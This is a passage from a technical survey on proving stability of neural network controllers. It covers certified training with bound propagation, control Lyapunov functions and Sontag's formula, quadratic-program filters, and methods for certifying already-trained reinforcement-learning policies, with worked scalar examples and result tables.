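When verification fails, their procedure returns the counterexamples to training and starts another round. On the pendulum, the PLNet passed in the first round every time, while the plain network needed 5.4 rounds on average. The joint training and verification stage took 57 seconds with the PLNet and 93 seconds with the plain network.

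The PLNet is probably faster because of its upper and lower limits on how fast V can grow, not because it skips the positivity check. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also made a plain network positive by cutting off its negative values and adding a small multiple of the distance from the target. That version needed 9.4 rounds and 152 seconds, more than the plain network with both conditions to check. When they loosened the PLNet's upper limit on the path-tracking car, the joint stage took between 45 and 50 seconds for every value of ν up to 8, but 867 seconds for ν = 16. They ran each setting only once, and the pendulum showed no such jump. They also warn that training can fail if the limits are too tight.

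The PLNet did not save time overall on the pendulum. Fitting it to the initial controller took longer, and the whole procedure averaged 259 seconds, compared with 243 seconds for the plain network. Its advantage was a larger certified region. A simple quadratic V also passed in the first round and finished in 159 seconds.

### Training on the verifier's own bounds

Small weights and well-shaped Lyapunov functions make tight bounds more likely, but the training loss can also include the bounds themselves. Bound propagation consists of differentiable operations, such as multiplication and addition, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to tighten the bounds.

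Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, do this with a fast verifier that does no splitting. Starting from a box of initial states, they compute a box guaranteed to contain every possible next state, then a box around the states after that, and so on for a fixed number of steps. Their loss rewards boxes that move towards a goal and avoid obstacles, and penalises the boxes' volume.

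Two controllers for a unicycle, a simple vehicle with a position and a heading, differed in training only in the weight on the volume penalty. They behaved almost identically in simulation, but the computed boxes were much tighter for the controller trained with the larger penalty. This is unusually direct evidence that a controller can become easier to bound without performing better. The evidence comes from plots of sampled trajectories and does not include measured verification times.

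Chaudhury and colleagues prove that the vehicle reaches its goal and avoids obstacles, which is a different property from Lyapunov stability. In one experiment, the box after 23 steps lay inside the box after 22, so any trajectory that enters the earlier box stays there. This shows that the vehicle remains near its goal, but not that it converges to a point. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) also trains on propagated bounds, to prove that neighbouring trajectories of the closed loop approach one another.

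### Certified training with branch-and-bound

Shi and colleagues apply this idea to Lyapunov stability. The decrease condition has to hold over a large box, and bounds computed for the whole box at once are too loose to train with. So they split the box during training, as a verifier would.

They measure the violation at a state, g(x), in nearly the same way as Yang and colleagues, so it is positive exactly where the conditions fail. For a region R, bound propagation gives a number ḡ(R) that is at least as large as g(x) for every x in R. If ḡ(R) is zero or less, the condition holds throughout R. The training loss is

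average over R of [max(0, ḡ(R) + ε) + λ·max(0, g(x_R) + ε)] + size term,

where x_R is the worst state that a gradient search finds in R, and ε and λ are both 0.0001. The search for counterexamples therefore remains in the loss, but with a small weight.

In the network with the parameter w, the controller's output at each state is −1.5x whatever w is, so training on counterexamples gives no reason to change w. But for x between 0.4 and 0.6, the upper bound on the next state is 0.5x + 0.05w, so gradient descent on the bound lowers w until the proof succeeds.

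The size term prevents the certified region from collapsing. Shi and colleagues fix the level at ρ = 1, draw random states from the box, and penalise high values of V if too few of these states lie inside the sublevel set. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they do not need candidate states from an LQR controller.

The procedure has four steps.

1. Divide the box into a coarse grid. For the planar quadrotor, this gives 46,336 regions.
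2. Compute ḡ for each region and update the parameters of the controller and V by gradient descent on the loss.
3. After each pass through the regions, cut in half every region where ḡ is still positive. Try the cut along each state variable and keep the one that gives the two halves the lowest total loss. Then return to step 2.
4. When training ends, load the regions into α,β-CROWN, which checks them all and continues to split those it cannot yet prove.

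The quadrotor's training ended with 29 million regions, and the bounds already proved the condition on 95.6% of them. A uniform grid with the same number of regions would have only 17 or 18 divisions along each of the six state variables. Training instead splits regions only where the bounds are loose, so the small regions are concentrated where the proof requires them.

A region that passes early in training may fail later, because every update changes the networks. The proof therefore depends only on the final check, which covers the whole box with the final weights. Without the stored regions, α,β-CROWN would start again from the full box and probably split it differently. For the quadrotor, the final check took 144 seconds without the stored regions and 49 seconds with them.

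### Results with full state measurement

Shi and colleagues compare their results with those of Yang and colleagues on the same plants. The table shows the pendulum and the car with the looser input limits, and the verification times for certified bounds include reuse of the stored regions.

| Plant | Trained on | Training time | Verification time | Certified region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | counterexamples | 8.4 min | 33 s | 239 |
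| Pendulum | certified bounds | 1.7 min | 1.8 s | 505 |
| Path-tracking car | counterexamples | 12.4 min | 39 s | 18.3 |
| Path-tracking car | certified bounds | 3.3 min | 3.0 s | 20.8 |
| Planar quadrotor | counterexamples | 8.1 min | 1.1 h | 3.29 |
| Planar quadrotor | certified bounds | 1.5 h | 49 s | 54.39 |

The method also produced a verified controller for PVTOL, the aircraft model on which Wu and colleagues' corrected code could not finish training. The controller took an hour to train and 16 seconds to verify.

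For the planar quadrotor, verification became about 80 times faster, but training became 11 times slower. The total rose from 1.24 hours to 1.51. Certified training moved the work from one stage to the other and obtained a much larger region for about a fifth more time. (On the output-feedback quadrotor, where verification had taken 8.9 hours, the total fell as well.)

The certified region has a volume of 54.39, only about 1% of the box's volume of about 5,400. Volume comparisons in six dimensions can be misleading, because a box with 1% of the volume has sides 46% as long. Similarly, the sixteenfold gain in volume over Yang and colleagues makes the region about 1.6 times as wide in each direction. But the size term for the quadrotor had a target of 10% of the random states inside the region, so training fell well short.

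### What the speed-up measures

Verification can be faster because the verifier is better, because the networks are easier to bound, or because the controller is more stable and so leaves a larger margin to prove. One or more of these could explain the factor of 80.

Reusing the stored regions speeds up verification by a factor of about three without changing the networks. The remaining factor of about 27 reflects several changes combined. The verification times for the older method match those that Yang and colleagues published in 2024, so newer hardware or software may explain some of the difference. Li and colleagues, whose tutorial shares two authors with the paper on certified training, say only that this kind of training makes a planar quadrotor controller five times faster to verify. They do not describe the comparison, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. Certified training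 seems to make the networks easier to bound, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

Comparing verifiers on the same network separates the verifier's effect on speed from the effect of training. When Yang and colleagues ran their verification on the PVTOL networks of Wu and colleagues, it took 217 seconds instead of 1,935 for the same part of the box. Ladner and colleagues include networks trained with the method of Shi and colleagues as a benchmark in the verification competition, so every program is tested on the same controller and Lyapunov function. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes a verifier that detects when a ReLU stays active or stays inactive throughout part of the input region and uses this to speed up the proof. According to the paper, earlier methods had to modify the network to get this benefit, and so did not verify the original.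 Of these gains in speed, only those from a better verifier are available to someone who must certify an existing policy.

How easy a network is to bound also depends on which method computes the bounds. Xiao and colleagues cite a case in which two certification methods for image classifiers each worked much less well on networks trained for the other. Shi and colleagues train on the same kind of bounds that α,β-CROWN uses in the final check. This helps them, but it is unclear how well another verifier would work on their controllers.

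A certified region can grow because the controller stabilises more states, because V fits the region of attraction better, or because the bounds have become tight enough to prove what was already true. A larger region therefore does not prove that the controller is more stable. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) separates some of these effects by comparing the certified region before training, after training only the certificate for a fixed controller, and after training both. Any gain from the second to the third comes from letting the controller change, though the new controller could be easier to bound rather than more stable. Simulating both controllers from states outside their certified regions would help to distinguish these two cases.

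### The limit to few state variables

The plants that Shi and colleagues control with full state measurement have at most six state variables. They acknowledge this limit, which they share with earlier work on neural Lyapunov control. Tighter bounds mean fewer cuts, but the number of pieces still grows exponentially with the state dimension. Halving a box along every axis gives 64 pieces with six state variables and 4,096 with twelve. Even for the quadrotor, α,β-CROWN processed 154 million pieces in the final check. Shi and colleagues suggest that training could handle higher dimensions by splitting on the activity of neurons as well as on the state, but they have not yet tried this.

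## Learning the Lyapunov function first and computing the controller from it

A controller network can be hard to bound even when the closed loop is stable. A third approach has no controller network and learns only a function V that can be decreased at every state by some permitted input. While the system runs, the controller computes such an input from the current state, either with a formula or by solving a small optimisation problem.

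### Control Lyapunov functions

For a discrete-time plant x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), Ledesma Martin and Pauli define a control Lyapunov function as a function V with V(0) = 0 such that, for every nonzero x, V(x) > 0 and some input u gives V(f(x, u)) < V(x). Unlike an ordinary Lyapunov function, which is defined for the closed loop under a particular controller, it is defined for the plant alone. For the scalar plant x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), V = x² is a control Lyapunov function because the input −2x brings any x to zero in one step. If inputs are limited to |u| ≤ 1, V satisfies the definition only for |x| < 1.

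Most of the theory concerns continuous time and plants that are affine in the input:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Many robots have this form, with motor torques as inputs. The rate of change of V is then

V̇ = a(x) + b(x)u, with a = ∇V·f and b = ∇V·g.

Here a is the rate at which V would change without any input, and b measures how strongly each input affects that rate. If b is not zero and the inputs have no limits, a large enough input in the right direction makes V fall. If b is zero, the inputs cannot change the rate, so V must fall without them. V is therefore a control Lyapunov function exactly when a(x) < 0 at every non-equilibrium state where b(x) = 0.

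### Artstein's theorem and Sontag's formula

Even if some input decreases V at each state, neighbouring states might need very different inputs, and a usable controller should not jump between them. Artstein (1983), in *Stabilization with relaxed controls*, proved that for plants affine in the input, a continuous stabilising controller exists exactly when a smooth control Lyapunov function does. Continuity at the equilibrium itself also requires that small inputs be enough to decrease V near it. For other plants the theorem holds only with relaxed controls, which mix several inputs, in effect by switching rapidly between them.

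Artstein's proof did not provide a practical way to compute the controller. Sontag (1989), in *A 'universal' construction of Artstein's theorem on nonlinear stabilization*, gave an explicit formula. For a single input it is

u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴)) / b where b ≠ 0, and u = 0 where b = 0.

Substituting this into V̇ = a + bu gives V̇ = −√(a² + b⁴), which is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium. Sontag found the formula by treating a and b at each fixed state as the coefficients of a one-dimensional linear system and solving an LQR problem for it. He chose the weights in the cost so that the input stays small where b is small.

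For the plant ẋ = x + u and V = x²/2, we have a = x² and b = x, and Sontag's formula gives u = −(1 + √2)x, or about −2.41x. This is also the LQR controller for the cost x² + u². But doubling V to x² changes the controller to about −3.24x, even though the same inputs decrease both versions of V.

In *Control Lyapunov Functions for Optimality in Sontag-Type Control*, Bongard and Lohmann (2026) study a variant of Sontag's formula that does not depend on the scale of V and includes the LQR's weights on state and input. They prove that if V is the LQR's value function, meaning the total cost still to come from each state, the variant matches the LQR at the equilibrium. If V is the value function of the nonlinear plant, the variant gives the optimal controller everywhere. In their simulation of a pendulum released 67 degrees from upright, the variant with the LQR's value function stabilised the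 pendulum, while the LQR did not.

### The smallest sufficient input

Instead of using Sontag's formula, a designer can choose a decrease rate c and compute the smallest input that achieves it. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) states the problem as

minimise ‖u‖² subject to a(x) + b(x)u ≤ −cV(x).

This is a quadratic program: the objective is quadratic in u and the constraint is linear.

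With one constraint and no input limits, the solution has a closed form. Let r = a + cV, the amount by which V̇ exceeds its target when the input is zero. If r ≤ 0, V already falls fast enough and the best input is zero. Otherwise, the input must lower V̇ by r. Any part of u perpendicular to b makes the input longer without affecting V̇, so the shortest sufficient input points along b:

u = −r bᵀ / ‖b‖².

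*Unifying Controller Design for Stabilizing Nonlinear Systems with Norm-Bounded Control Inputs* (Li, Sun and Weiland, 2024) shows that Sontag's formula is the same expression with √(a² + ‖b‖⁴) in place of cV.

Because of the division by b, the input grows without limit if r stays positive as b approaches zero. A control Lyapunov function only has to satisfy a < 0 where b = 0, but the quadratic program requires a ≤ −cV there. If the designer chooses too fast a decrease, a valid function can therefore produce very large inputs or leave the program with no solution.

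### A valid certificate with a poor controller

In discrete time the decrease condition is usually not linear in u, but it is easy to solve for the scalar plant. With V = x², κ = 0.19 and no input limit, V must shrink to at most 0.81 of its value at each step, so |2x + u| must be at most 0.9|x|. For positive x, any input from −2.9x to −1.1x satisfies this, and the smallest in magnitude is u = −1.1x. The closed loop is then x(t+1) = 0.9x(t).

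Suppose each step costs x² + u². With u = −1.1x, a step costs 2.21x², and x² is multiplied by 0.81 each time, so the total cost is 2.21/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 11.6 times the squared starting state. The LQR controller for this cost, u = −1.618x, multiplies the state by 0.382 at each step and has a total cost of 4.24 times the squared starting state. V = x² proves that both controllers are stable.

Choosing the smallest sufficient input at every step, u = −1.1x, uses more input overall than the LQR, because a weaker correction now leaves a larger state to correct later. The sum of u² is about 6.4 times the squared starting state, compared with about 3.1 times for the LQR. Raising κ to about 0.854 would make the smallest sufficient input equal to the LQR's.

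With several state variables, performance also depends on the shape of V and on the rule that turns V into an input. *Formally Verified Physics-Informed Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to approximate a rescaled value function for a two-variable oscillator. It then derives two controllers from that network, one using Sontag's formula and the other using the formula for optimal control. In a simulation from one starting state, the controller based on Sontag's formula accumulated the higher cost.

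### What has to be proved

The verifier now has to show that at every state in the region, at least one permitted input decreases V, rather than that a particular network does. Searching directly over all inputs at all states would be harder than checking one controller, but the plant's affine form simplifies the task.

If each input has an upper and lower limit, the permitted inputs form a box, and since V̇ is linear in u, its lowest value is at a corner of that box. A motor with a torque limit, for example, has two corners, which are full torque in either direction. If neither makes V fall fast enough, no torque in between will. *Convex synthesis and verification of control-Lyapunov and barrier functions with input constraints* (Dai and Permenter, 2022) uses this fact to check polynomial functions V, by proving that any state where no corner makes V fall fast enough lies outside the sublevel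 set V < ρ.

This proof can use any permitted input at each state, so it can cover more states than a proof for one explicit controller. On a plant with two state variables and |u| ≤ 0.4, Dai and Permenter certified a larger sublevel set of the same V than they could by searching for a polynomial controller. They also certified a function for a three-dimensional quadrotor. In simulation, the quadrotor recovered from starts 10 metres away and from a roll of 140 degrees under a quadratic-program controller based on that function.

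Without input limits, the proof has to cover only the states where b = 0. Liu and colleagues check this condition with an SMT solver. For a chain of six masses and springs, which has 12 state variables, they proved in under a second that a quadratic V from an LQR design is a control Lyapunov function on the whole state space. This plant is mostly linear, so the result is weak evidence about 12-variable plants in general. Their oscillator has no quadratic control Lyapunov function that works everywhere, and they certified a much larger region for it with the neural V than with the quadratic one.

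Leaving the controller unspecified gained very little for the oscillator. The control Lyapunov condition held up to the level 0.8334 of the neural V, and the explicit near-optimal controller was verified up to 0.8317. The comparison with polynomial controllers may therefore partly reflect the limits of polynomials.

### Input limits, jumps and model error

Adding input limits can leave a previously solvable program with no solution. On the scalar plant with |u| ≤ 1, the condition for κ = 0.19 needs an input of size 1.1|x|, so it can be met only for |x| up to about 0.91. At x = 0.95 the program has no solution, although the input −1 would move the state to 0.9 and the system could still reach zero.

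The usual remedy is a slack variable, which lets V fall more slowly than required, or even rise, at a high penalty. With slack, the program returns −1 at both x = 0.95 and x = 1.1, but the state recovers only from x = 0.95 and diverges from x = 1.1. Slack ensures that the controller always has an output, but the stability proof covers only the states where the slack is zero.

Sontag's formula can also exceed the limits when a smaller input would work. An input of length at most 1 can lower V̇ by at most ‖b‖, so it can make V fall exactly when a < ‖b‖. Li, Sun and Weiland describe an earlier modification by Lin and Sontag that divides the input by 1 + √(1 + ‖b‖²). Wherever a < ‖b‖, the modified input stays within length 1 and still makes V fall.

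The chosen input can also jump when a program has several constraints, such as a decrease condition combined with safety conditions. *Reformulations of Quadratic Programs for Lipschitz Continuity* (Agrawal, Lee and Panagou, 2025) gives an example with two inputs, where the program finds the input closest to (−2, 0) that satisfies u₁ ≤ 1 and u₁ + xu₂ ≥ 1 + x. When x is just below zero, the solution is close to (1, 0). When x is just above zero, u₁ cannot exceed 1, so u₂ must be at least 1 and the solution is (1, 1). The second input jumps from about 0 to 1, although both constraints change smoothly with x. *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers* (2023) discusses a known counterexample in which the solution is irregular even though the permitted set always has a nonempty interior.

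A jump in the control input can make the actuators chatter. It also undermines the proof, which usually assumes that the closed loop has a unique trajectory from each starting state. Agrawal and colleagues start from a fallback input that satisfies every constraint and varies smoothly enough with the state. They then move towards the desired input, but no farther than the distance from the fallback to the nearest constraint. The resulting input has a closed form and cannot jump, though it may be farther from the desired input than the original program's solution.

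Model error is especially dangerous for the smallest sufficient input because that input meets the decrease condition with no margin. If the real plant is x(t+1) = 2.2x(t) + u(t), the input −1.1x makes the state grow by 10% per step, whereas the LQR input −1.618x still shrinks it to 0.58 of its previous value.

A robust margin guards against such errors. Wei and colleagues consider a disturbance that enters the plant through a matrix G and has size at most ε(x). They add its largest possible effect on V̇, ‖∇V·G‖ε(x), to V̇ and require the sum to be negative outside a small ball around the target. This guarantees that the state comes close to the target and stays there, though a persistent disturbance can prevent exact convergence. They use this condition to train a controller network, but it can also serve as the constraint of a quadratic program.

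For the scalar plant with a coefficient anywhere between 1.8 and 2.2, the smallest input that guarantees κ = 0.19 is −1.3x. If the coefficient is 2, the cost falls from 11.6 to about 5.3 times the squared starting state. But the limit |u| ≤ 1 allows this input only for |x| up to 0.77, so the margin shrinks the certified region.

The controller also has to compute its input within each control period. With one constraint, this takes only a few arithmetic operations beyond the gradient of V, but several constraints usually require a solver. If the plant is not affine in the input, the optimization problem may not be quadratic, and a solver could return a suboptimal input or fail to find a permitted input when one exists. Li, Sun and Weiland recommend explicit formulas for hardware with limited computing power.

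### Filtering a learned policy

The quadratic program can also keep the control input close to an existing policy's output, π(x), by minimising ‖u − π(x)‖² instead of ‖u‖². If π(x) meets the decrease condition, the program leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the program replaces it with the nearest input that does.

*Stability Enhancement in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Control Lyapunov Function* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) filters a policy in this way during training, so that exploration does not destabilise the system. The filter takes V from an LQR design and includes input limits, a slack variable and a term that discourages abrupt changes. It also adjusts the strength of the constraint according to the difference between the predicted and actual change in V. This can compensate for an inaccurate model, but only after errors have occurred, so it does not replace a proven margin.

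Adding a filter to an existing policy does not certify the policy itself, because the proof applies to the policy and filter together. Suppose the policy for the scalar plant is u = −0.5x, which does not stabilize it. With κ = 0.19, the filter replaces the policy's output with −1.1x at every state except zero, so nothing of the original controller remains. The filter would leave the policy u = −1.5x unchanged. How often the filter intervenes therefore indicates how much the certified system differs from the original policy. A filter that intervenes often may also lose the performance the policy was trained to achieve.

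### Learning V and a formula-based controller together

Pauli and Barreau combine this approach with joint training. Their V is a PLNet, the network whose growth has built-in upper and lower limits. Their controller is

u = −Kx − bᵀ max(0, h) / (‖b‖² + ε),

where −Kx is a linear controller that stabilises the plant near the target, and h is the amount by which V̇ under that controller exceeds its target. The target is −‖∇V‖ω(x), where ω is a second learned network. Apart from the small constant ε, this is the closed form of a filter around −Kx. The constant prevents division by zero, but it also means that the correction does almost nothing where b is close to zero. Training therefore has to find a V that already falls under −Kx at those states.

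Pauli and Barreau train by comparing the closed loop with a surrogate, an artificial system that is stable for any network weights. Where V falls fast enough, the surrogate moves as the closed loop does. Elsewhere, it removes just enough of the motion along ∇V to reach the target rate. The loss is the squared difference between the two systems. Real inputs may be unable to produce the surrogate's motion, so the surrogate's stability does not by itself guarantee the closed loop's. Pauli and Barreau prove that the real closed loop is stable if the difference stays below ω everywhere outside a neighbourhood that the linear controller stabilises. The size of the difference is the shortfall in V's rate of decrease, divided by ‖∇V‖, so the loss is close to the one in ordinary joint training.

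They tested the method on two plants with two state variables and no input limits, training five times with different random seeds. They simulated each controller from 12 starts inside the training box and 12 outside it. On the first plant, which has a destabilising cubic term, the LQR converged from 8 of the 24 starts, and every other controller converged from all of them. The learned controller was no better than the quadratic program with a simple quadratic V. It settled in 7.3 seconds with an integral of u² of 16.9, compared with 7.1 seconds and 18.8 for the quadratic program.

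The differences were larger for the second plant, a Van der Pol oscillator. The table lists median settling times and input energies over the converged runs that started inside the box, and the peak is the largest input in any of those runs.

| Controller | Converged, of 24 | Settling time | Input energy | Peak input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | 22 | 14.8 s | 15.4 | 16.9 |
| Sontag's formula, quadratic V | 24 | 18.1 s | 12.1 | 41.8 |
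| Sontag's formula, learned V | 24 | 7.9 s | 396 | 167 |
| Quadratic program, quadratic V | 24 | 28.8 s | 49,000 | 7,113 |
| Quadratic program, learned V | 24 | 16.4 s | 672 | 13,000 |
| Pauli and Barreau, fast decrease | 24 | 6.0 s | 20,000 | 8,614 |
| Pauli and Barreau, reduced decrease far from the target | 24 | 12.6 s | 166 | 28.7 |

The learned controller with the reduced decrease rate settled faster than the LQR but used about ten times as much input energy. Sontag's formula with the quadratic V used the least energy and settled more slowly than both. The quadratic program's enormous input peaks probably come from states where b is close to zero. An input of 7,113, held for one simulation step of 0.005 seconds, would change the oscillator's velocity by about 36, but the training box extends only to 7. No real motor could follow such commands, and with realistic input limits the program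 would often have no solution.

Pauli and Barreau tested their learned V at random points where b = 0, inside the training box and somewhat beyond it, and found no violation of the control Lyapunov condition. In a separate check of the controller on a grid, V failed to fall fast enough only at some states near the target. Neither check is a formal proof. For the quadratic V, the condition has a short proof by hand on both plants, because an input that cancels the nonlinear term and adds −Kx makes V fall everywhere except at the target.

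## Certifying a policy that is already trained

Every method described so far either trains the controller with a proof in mind or computes it from a function chosen for the proof. Someone who already has a working policy may not want to retrain or replace it.

### The case for leaving the policy alone

Suppose a company has run a machine under the same policy for a year. The operating record, tests and any approval all concern one set of weights. Retraining produces a different function, so the company has to gather that evidence again. If a supplier owns the policy, the company may have no right to retrain it, or may lack the simulator and data to do so. An assessor also needs a verdict on the policy as it stands.

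Retraining can also destroy the behaviour that made the policy useful. The loss that Yang and colleagues use for joint training rewards a valid proof and a large certified region, but it has no term for speed, energy use or comfort. The harm could be severe for a pendulum that Long and colleagues study, whose motor has only a fifth of the torque needed to hold it horizontal. The pendulum has to swing back and forth to build up momentum before it can reach the top, and reinforcement learning finds policies that do this. Long and colleagues report that earlier methods could usually verify only small neighbourhoods of the upright position for this task. Replacing the learned policy with one of those certified controllers would provide a proof near the top, but the new controller might not be able to swing the pendulum up.

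Keeping the controller fixed can also make the search for a proof easier. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, point out that for a linear plant, a fixed controller and a fixed decrease rate, their search for a quadratic Lyapunov function is convex. A solver can then find a solution whenever one exists, up to numerical precision. If the controller's weights can also change, the problem is no longer convex, and training can get stuck. The proof does not depend on how the weights were obtained, so the designer can use any training method, including ones that work only with a simulator.

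This explains why researchers have developed methods that certify a network as it is, though it doesn't make a given policy provable. Three of these methods differ mainly in what information about the policy they start with.

### Distance to a controller known to be stable

If a stable controller tolerates small errors in its input, then any network that stays close enough to it is stable as well, or nearly so. Take the plant x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) with the baseline controller u = −1.5x, and suppose that a network's output never differs from the baseline by more than γ. Then

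|x(t+1)| ≤ 0.5|x(t)| + γ,

so the state shrinks whenever |x| is above 2γ, and it ends up within 2γ of zero or arbitrarily close to that range. The bound on the error cannot prove more than this: the network u = −1.5x + 0.01, which settles at 0.02, has γ = 0.01.

*Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) applies this argument to networks that imitate model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller plans its next N inputs by solving an optimisation problem, applies the first one, and plans again at the next step. Engineers know how to make such controllers stable, but solving the problem can take too long on cheap hardware, so they train a network on the controller's outputs. The network is fast but has no stability guarantee.

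To restore the guarantee, Schwan and colleagues start from a robust form of MPC that tolerates any input error up to a chosen size. They then solve a single mixed-integer program to compute the largest gap between the network and the MPC controller over the whole region. The program encodes the network as Dai and colleagues do, and it encodes the MPC controller with a binary variable for each inequality in its planning problem.

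The test plant is a power converter with two state variables, current and voltage. The input is a duty cycle between 0 and 1, and the MPC controller tolerates input errors of up to 0.1. A network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, trained on 5,000 of the controller's outputs, differed from it by at most 0.073. Because this error is within the tolerance, the state is proven to converge to a small set around the target. Inside that set, a linear controller takes over and brings the state to the target. The complete proof therefore covers the network together with this switch, which slightly changes the trained policy.

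The second method of Schwan and colleagues does not need a robust baseline. The MPC controller's planned cost J\*(x) is a Lyapunov function for the MPC controller, and it may also decrease under the network. They check this directly, by searching for a state where

J\*(x(t+1)) − J\*(x(t)) > −ε‖x(t)‖²,

with x(t+1) computed from the network's input. For a second network on the same converter, the gap to the MPC controller reached 0.24, yet the search found no such state. The result is weaker than it looks, because it guarantees convergence only from some neighbourhood of the target, and the neighbourhood that Schwan and colleagues could compute was very conservative. They also ran this network on an inexpensive microcontroller, where it computed each input in under 28 microseconds.

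Checking the Lyapunov decrease directly can prove stability when bounding the gap between the network and the MPC controller cannot. On a double integrator, an earlier method by Fabiani and Goulart could prove convergence to the target only if the network stayed within 0.0010 of the MPC controller and the gap changed very slowly from state to state. None of the networks that Schwan and colleagues trained came close enough, but the direct check proved stability for many of them, including some very small ones.

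Solution time is the main practical limit, since it grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Schwan and colleagues consider the times manageable, and compare them with the roughly 500 hours a sampling method needed to establish stability with 99% probability on a problem of similar size.

For policies from reinforcement learning, a more basic difficulty is that there may be no suitable baseline. A policy can be stable yet far from every controller that anyone has proved stable. On the scalar plant, u = −2.5x multiplies the state by −0.5 and is as stable as the baseline u = −1.5x. But the two controllers differ by |x|, which can be nearly r on the region |x| < r, and the baseline tolerates errors of only r/2 there. The method therefore suits networks trained to imitate a stable controller much better than policies learned from scratch.

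### Replacing the neurons with quadratic constraints

The second approach needs no baseline. It replaces each neuron with a simple inequality that the neuron is known to satisfy, then proves stability for every controller whose neurons satisfy these inequalities.

Let v be the input of a neuron and w = tanh(v) its output. The graph of tanh lies between the lines w = 0 and w = v. For inputs between −1 and 1, it lies between the closer lines w = 0.76v and w = v. In general, an output between the lines αv and βv satisfies

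(w − αv)(βv − w) ≥ 0,

because both factors have the same sign. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, combine these constraints with a quadratic Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx. For a linear plant, they look for a positive definite matrix P and a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 for each neuron such that

V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) + Σ λᵢ(wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) < 0

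for every combination of state x and neuron outputs w other than zero. The real outputs satisfy the constraints, so the sum is never negative for them, and V must fall. Everything in the condition is quadratic in x and w, so it amounts to requiring that a certain matrix be negative definite. P and the weights enter that matrix linearly, which makes the search a semidefinite program, a kind of convex problem for which good solvers exist.

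The choice of lines can determine whether the proof succeeds. Suppose the controller for the scalar plant is u = −1.5 tanh(x). If the proof uses only the lines w = 0 and w = v, it has to allow for tanh(x) being zero, in which case the plant doubles its state. But for |x| ≤ 1, tanh(x) lies between 0.76x and x, so the next state lies between 0.5x and 0.86x, and V = x² falls. The same argument works up to |x| of about 1.29. Beyond that, the controller is too weak and the state diverges, so in this case the method finds the whole region of attraction.

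The method loses precision with more neurons, for much the same reason as interval arithmetic. The controller u = −11.5 tanh(x) + 10 tanh(x) computes the same function as u = −1.5 tanh(x), but with two neurons. If the constraints treat these neurons as independent, the proof must cover the case where one is at its lower bounding line and the other is at its upper one. The proof then works only for |x| below about 0.37.

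The tighter lines are valid only while the neurons' inputs stay within the assumed limits. Yin and colleagues therefore add a second condition, which keeps the certified ellipsoid inside the set of states where the first layer's inputs respect those limits. They compute the limits for later layers by interval arithmetic. Wider limits allow a larger ellipsoid but loosen the lines, so Yin and colleagues suggest trying a range of widths and keeping the best result.

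Yin and colleagues applied the method to two policies trained by policy gradient, a standard form of reinforcement learning. Both networks had two layers of 32 tanh neurons. The first policy balanced a pendulum, a nonlinear plant with two state variables. To handle the nonlinearity, they treated the difference between the angle and its sine as one more block with known bounds. They treated the motor's torque limit the same way. The certified ellipsoid lies within 0.73 radians, or about 42 degrees, of upright.

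The second policy steered a car travelling at 28 metres per second, with four state variables describing its position and heading relative to the lane. The proof holds for a straight road and allows for unmodelled steering dynamics with a gain of up to 10%. Adding constraints that link each neuron's output at one time step to its output at the next increased the certified ellipsoid's volume by a factor of about 1.9. These constraints add a state variable for every neuron, so the semidefinite program takes longer to solve.

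These are formal proofs about policies trained by reinforcement learning, although Yin and colleagues adapted the pendulum policy's training to suit the proof. They held its biases at zero so that the upright position would be an equilibrium. Without this constraint, a policy might balance slightly off the vertical. Their theorem for linear plants allows an equilibrium elsewhere, but one has to find it first.

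An assessor can recheck a certificate of this kind without repeating the search, using only the matrix P, the weights λᵢ and an eigenvalue calculation. Calafiore and El Ghaoui did this for a scalar plant and a controller with two neurons, rounding the solver's numbers to four decimal places and confirming that the condition still held. Their version also proves that the total cost is at most 1.30 times the squared starting state, while the true value is 1.07. They chose the controller's weights by hand instead of training it, so the example shows that the calculation works but provides little evidence about realistic networks. They also warn that constraints valid for all inputs can be too loose when the plant is unstable.

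Other researchers use higher-degree polynomials, which can approximate an activation function or a region of attraction more closely than quadratics can. This work continues in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) and *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025).

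### Starting from the policy's own value function

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network alongside the policy to estimate the policy's value function J(x). This is the total future cost from state x, with each later step discounted by a further factor γ < 1 (in this subsection, γ is the discount factor). Long and colleagues use this estimate as an initial candidate for a Lyapunov function.

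The value function is a natural candidate because a state with a low remaining cost is usually close to the target. If ℓ(x) is the cost of the current step, then

J(x(t)) = ℓ(x(t)) + γJ(x(t+1)).

Without discounting, J would fall by ℓ at every step, and would be a Lyapunov function whenever it was finite and ℓ was positive away from the target. With discounting, J falls only where ℓ(x) is greater than (1 − γ)J(x). If γ is low enough, even an optimal policy can be unstable. The learned J also contains errors and may not be zero at the target.

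Long and colleagues correct it with a further network φ, called a residual:

V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + 0.01‖x‖².

Like the neural V of Yang and colleagues, it has the right sign everywhere for any weights. Training changes φ but not the policy or J.

They also relax the decrease condition. Let x₁, x₂, …, x_M be the next M states from x under the policy. Instead of requiring V(x₁) to be lower than V(x), they require that

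(1/M) Σ σᵢ(x)V(xᵢ) ≤ (1 − α)V(x),

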